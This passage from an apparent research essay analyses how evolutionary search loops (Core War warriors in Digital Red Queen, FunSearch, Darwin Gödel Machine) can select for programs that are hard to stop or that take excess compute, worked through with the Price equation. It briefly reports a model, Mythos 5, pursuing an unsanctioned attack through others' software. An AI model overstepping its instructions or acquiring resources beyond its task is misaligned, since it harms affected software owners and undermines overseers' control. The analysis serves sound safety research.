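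Evolution greatly improved the warriors. A warrior that the model wrote in one attempt beat only 1.7% of human-designed warriors on average. Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human designs, and 96.3% of those designs lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. The average evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of the designs, because it had adapted to one opponent. Repeated rounds of evolution produced more versatile warriors, including one that beat 80% of the human designs.

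Warriors with many threads tended to score best. The extra threads worked as spares, since an opponent had to stop every thread to win. They did not give a warrior more processor time, because the simulated computer runs one instruction for each warrior in turn. Among warriors with fewer threads, those that used more of the memory did better.

This finding comes from scores averaged over 1,920 archives. Kumar and colleagues call the average a rough guide, because each score depends on the opponents. The evidence that selection favoured many threads is that warriors with many threads scored higher. Their presence in the archive does not show this, because the archive was designed to keep warriors with different numbers of threads.

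Across 96 separate runs, the warriors' performance against human designs became more similar from round to round, while their code stayed as varied as before. The effect was weak, but it suggests that rewarding survival can produce similar behaviour through different code.

None of these warriors had a persistent goal, yet selection favoured programs that were hard to stop. Drexler calls such tendencies "tropisms", the biological term for movements such as a plant's growth towards light. In his account, AI systems can tend towards survival or gaining resources because of the incentives around them, without wanting either.

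The extra threads helped with survival, which was the task, so they were not strictly acquisitive. Bloat in genetic programming is a better counterexample, though a mild one, to the claim that selection needs persistent goals to act on. The programs had no goals, but their junk code used memory that the task did not need.

The table separates the kind of program from the kind of reward.

| | Reward for a set task | Reward for survival or copying |
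|---|---|---|
| Short programs | FunSearch | Digital Red Queen, Tierra |
| Agents | Darwin Gödel Machine | The ecosystem scenario |

In Digital Red Queen, people bred programs called warriors by choosing the reward and letting the search loop do the copying. The warriors could not run outside the simulated computer. But if people choose a score that rewards programs for being hard to stop, they can breed such programs, whether or not the programs have goals.

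### The Price equation with mutation

The Price equation makes it possible to calculate how a trait spreads without asking whether its carriers have goals. The version that Hendrycks used assumes exact copying. The full version, which *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* sets out in similar notation, also covers mutation:

change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*wδ*)/*w̄*.

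Here *z* and *w* are again the trait and the number of offspring, *w̄* is the average of *w*, *δ* is the average difference in the trait between a candidate and its offspring, and E is the average over all candidates. In words, the change in a trait equals the effect of selection plus the effect of changes between parents and offspring.

In *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, Frank (2012) divides evolutionary change into natural selection and everything else, including changes during transmission. He notes that people often use only the selection part, and that critics object to dropping the rest. In a search loop with a language model, the rest could matter a great deal.

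Suppose 10 of 100 candidates take more computing than their task needs. These candidates have a *z* of 1 and the others have a *z* of 0, so the average *z* is 0.1. If every candidate has one offspring, the average stays at 0.1.

Now suppose that taking extra computing raises a candidate's score. The 10 candidates with the trait have two offspring each and the other 90 average 0.889, so the next generation has 20 candidates with the trait and 80 without it. The covariance is the average of *wz* minus the product of the averages of *w* and *z*, which is 0.2 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, so the trait's share rises by 10 percentage points.

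Finally, suppose the mutation operator also adds the trait to 1% of the other candidates' offspring. This affects 0.8 of the 80 on average, so the second part of the equation is 0.9 × 0.889 × 0.01 = 0.008.

| Case | Change from selection | Change from mutation | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of offspring | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Extra computing doubles a candidate's offspring | +10 points | 0 | 20% |
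| The same, with mutation adding the trait | +10 points | +0.8 points | 20.8% |

Selection would favour taking extra compute if candidates that do so have more offspring, whether they are prompts, functions or agents. A persistent goal is only one possible reason why a candidate takes it. The evaluator can prevent this selection by making extra compute useless or penalising its use, as in Drexler's bounded services.

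### What the base model adds

Mutation can keep a trait common even when selection works against it. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) treats the ratio between selection and changes in transmission as the key to many problems in biology. Suppose candidates that take extra computing power have 5% fewer offspring and always pass the trait on, while mutation adds it to 1% of other candidates' offspring. Over many generations, the share of candidates with the trait settles at 1% divided by 5%, or 20%. If mutation added the trait to more than 5% of other candidates' offspring, every candidate would eventually have it.

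Most searches end long before reaching this balance, so the share of programs with the trait depends more on how common the trait was at the start and how often the base model's edits add it.

The base model may also bring more general tendencies. In October 2026, AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, examined why the language model Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack through other people's software. A model that oversteps its instructions in one setting might also write code that does so, or overstep them when it runs inside an evolved agent. But one incident is weak evidence of how often a model would add unnecessary computing to an ordinary program.

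Researchers could measure that rate by mutating programs without selection, as Gurkan and colleagues did, and counting how often a model's edits make a program reserve memory, start processes or request permissions that its task does not need. Repeating the test with several models would show how much the rate depends on the base model.

### The systems compared

The table compares what each system copies and rewards, how long a candidate runs, and what remains afterwards for later candidates to use.

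| System | What is copied | What is rewarded | How long a candidate runs | What persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | A self-copying program | Making copies | Until the reaper deletes it | Its offspring |
| Avida | A self-copying program | Making copies, with extra speed for set calculations | Until another organism replaces it | Its offspring |
| PromptBreeder | Task-prompts and a mutation-prompt | Correct answers | Up to 35 tokens for each question | The prompts, and worked examples in one version |
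| FunSearch | One function | A better solution, such as a larger cap set | Up to 30 seconds for cap sets | The code |
| AlphaEvolve | Marked blocks of code | Scores chosen by the user | Up to a limit, such as 1,000 seconds | The code, and sometimes the best object found so far |
| Digital Red Queen | A Core War program | Surviving and outlasting opponents | Up to 80,000 simulated steps | The code |
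| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's scaffold | Solving coding tasks, with a bonus for having few children | Until it finishes a task or reaches a time limit | The scaffold |
| Hyperagents | A scaffold that includes its own improvement code | Task scores, with a bonus for having few children | Up to a time limit | The scaffold, and sometimes notes for later generations |
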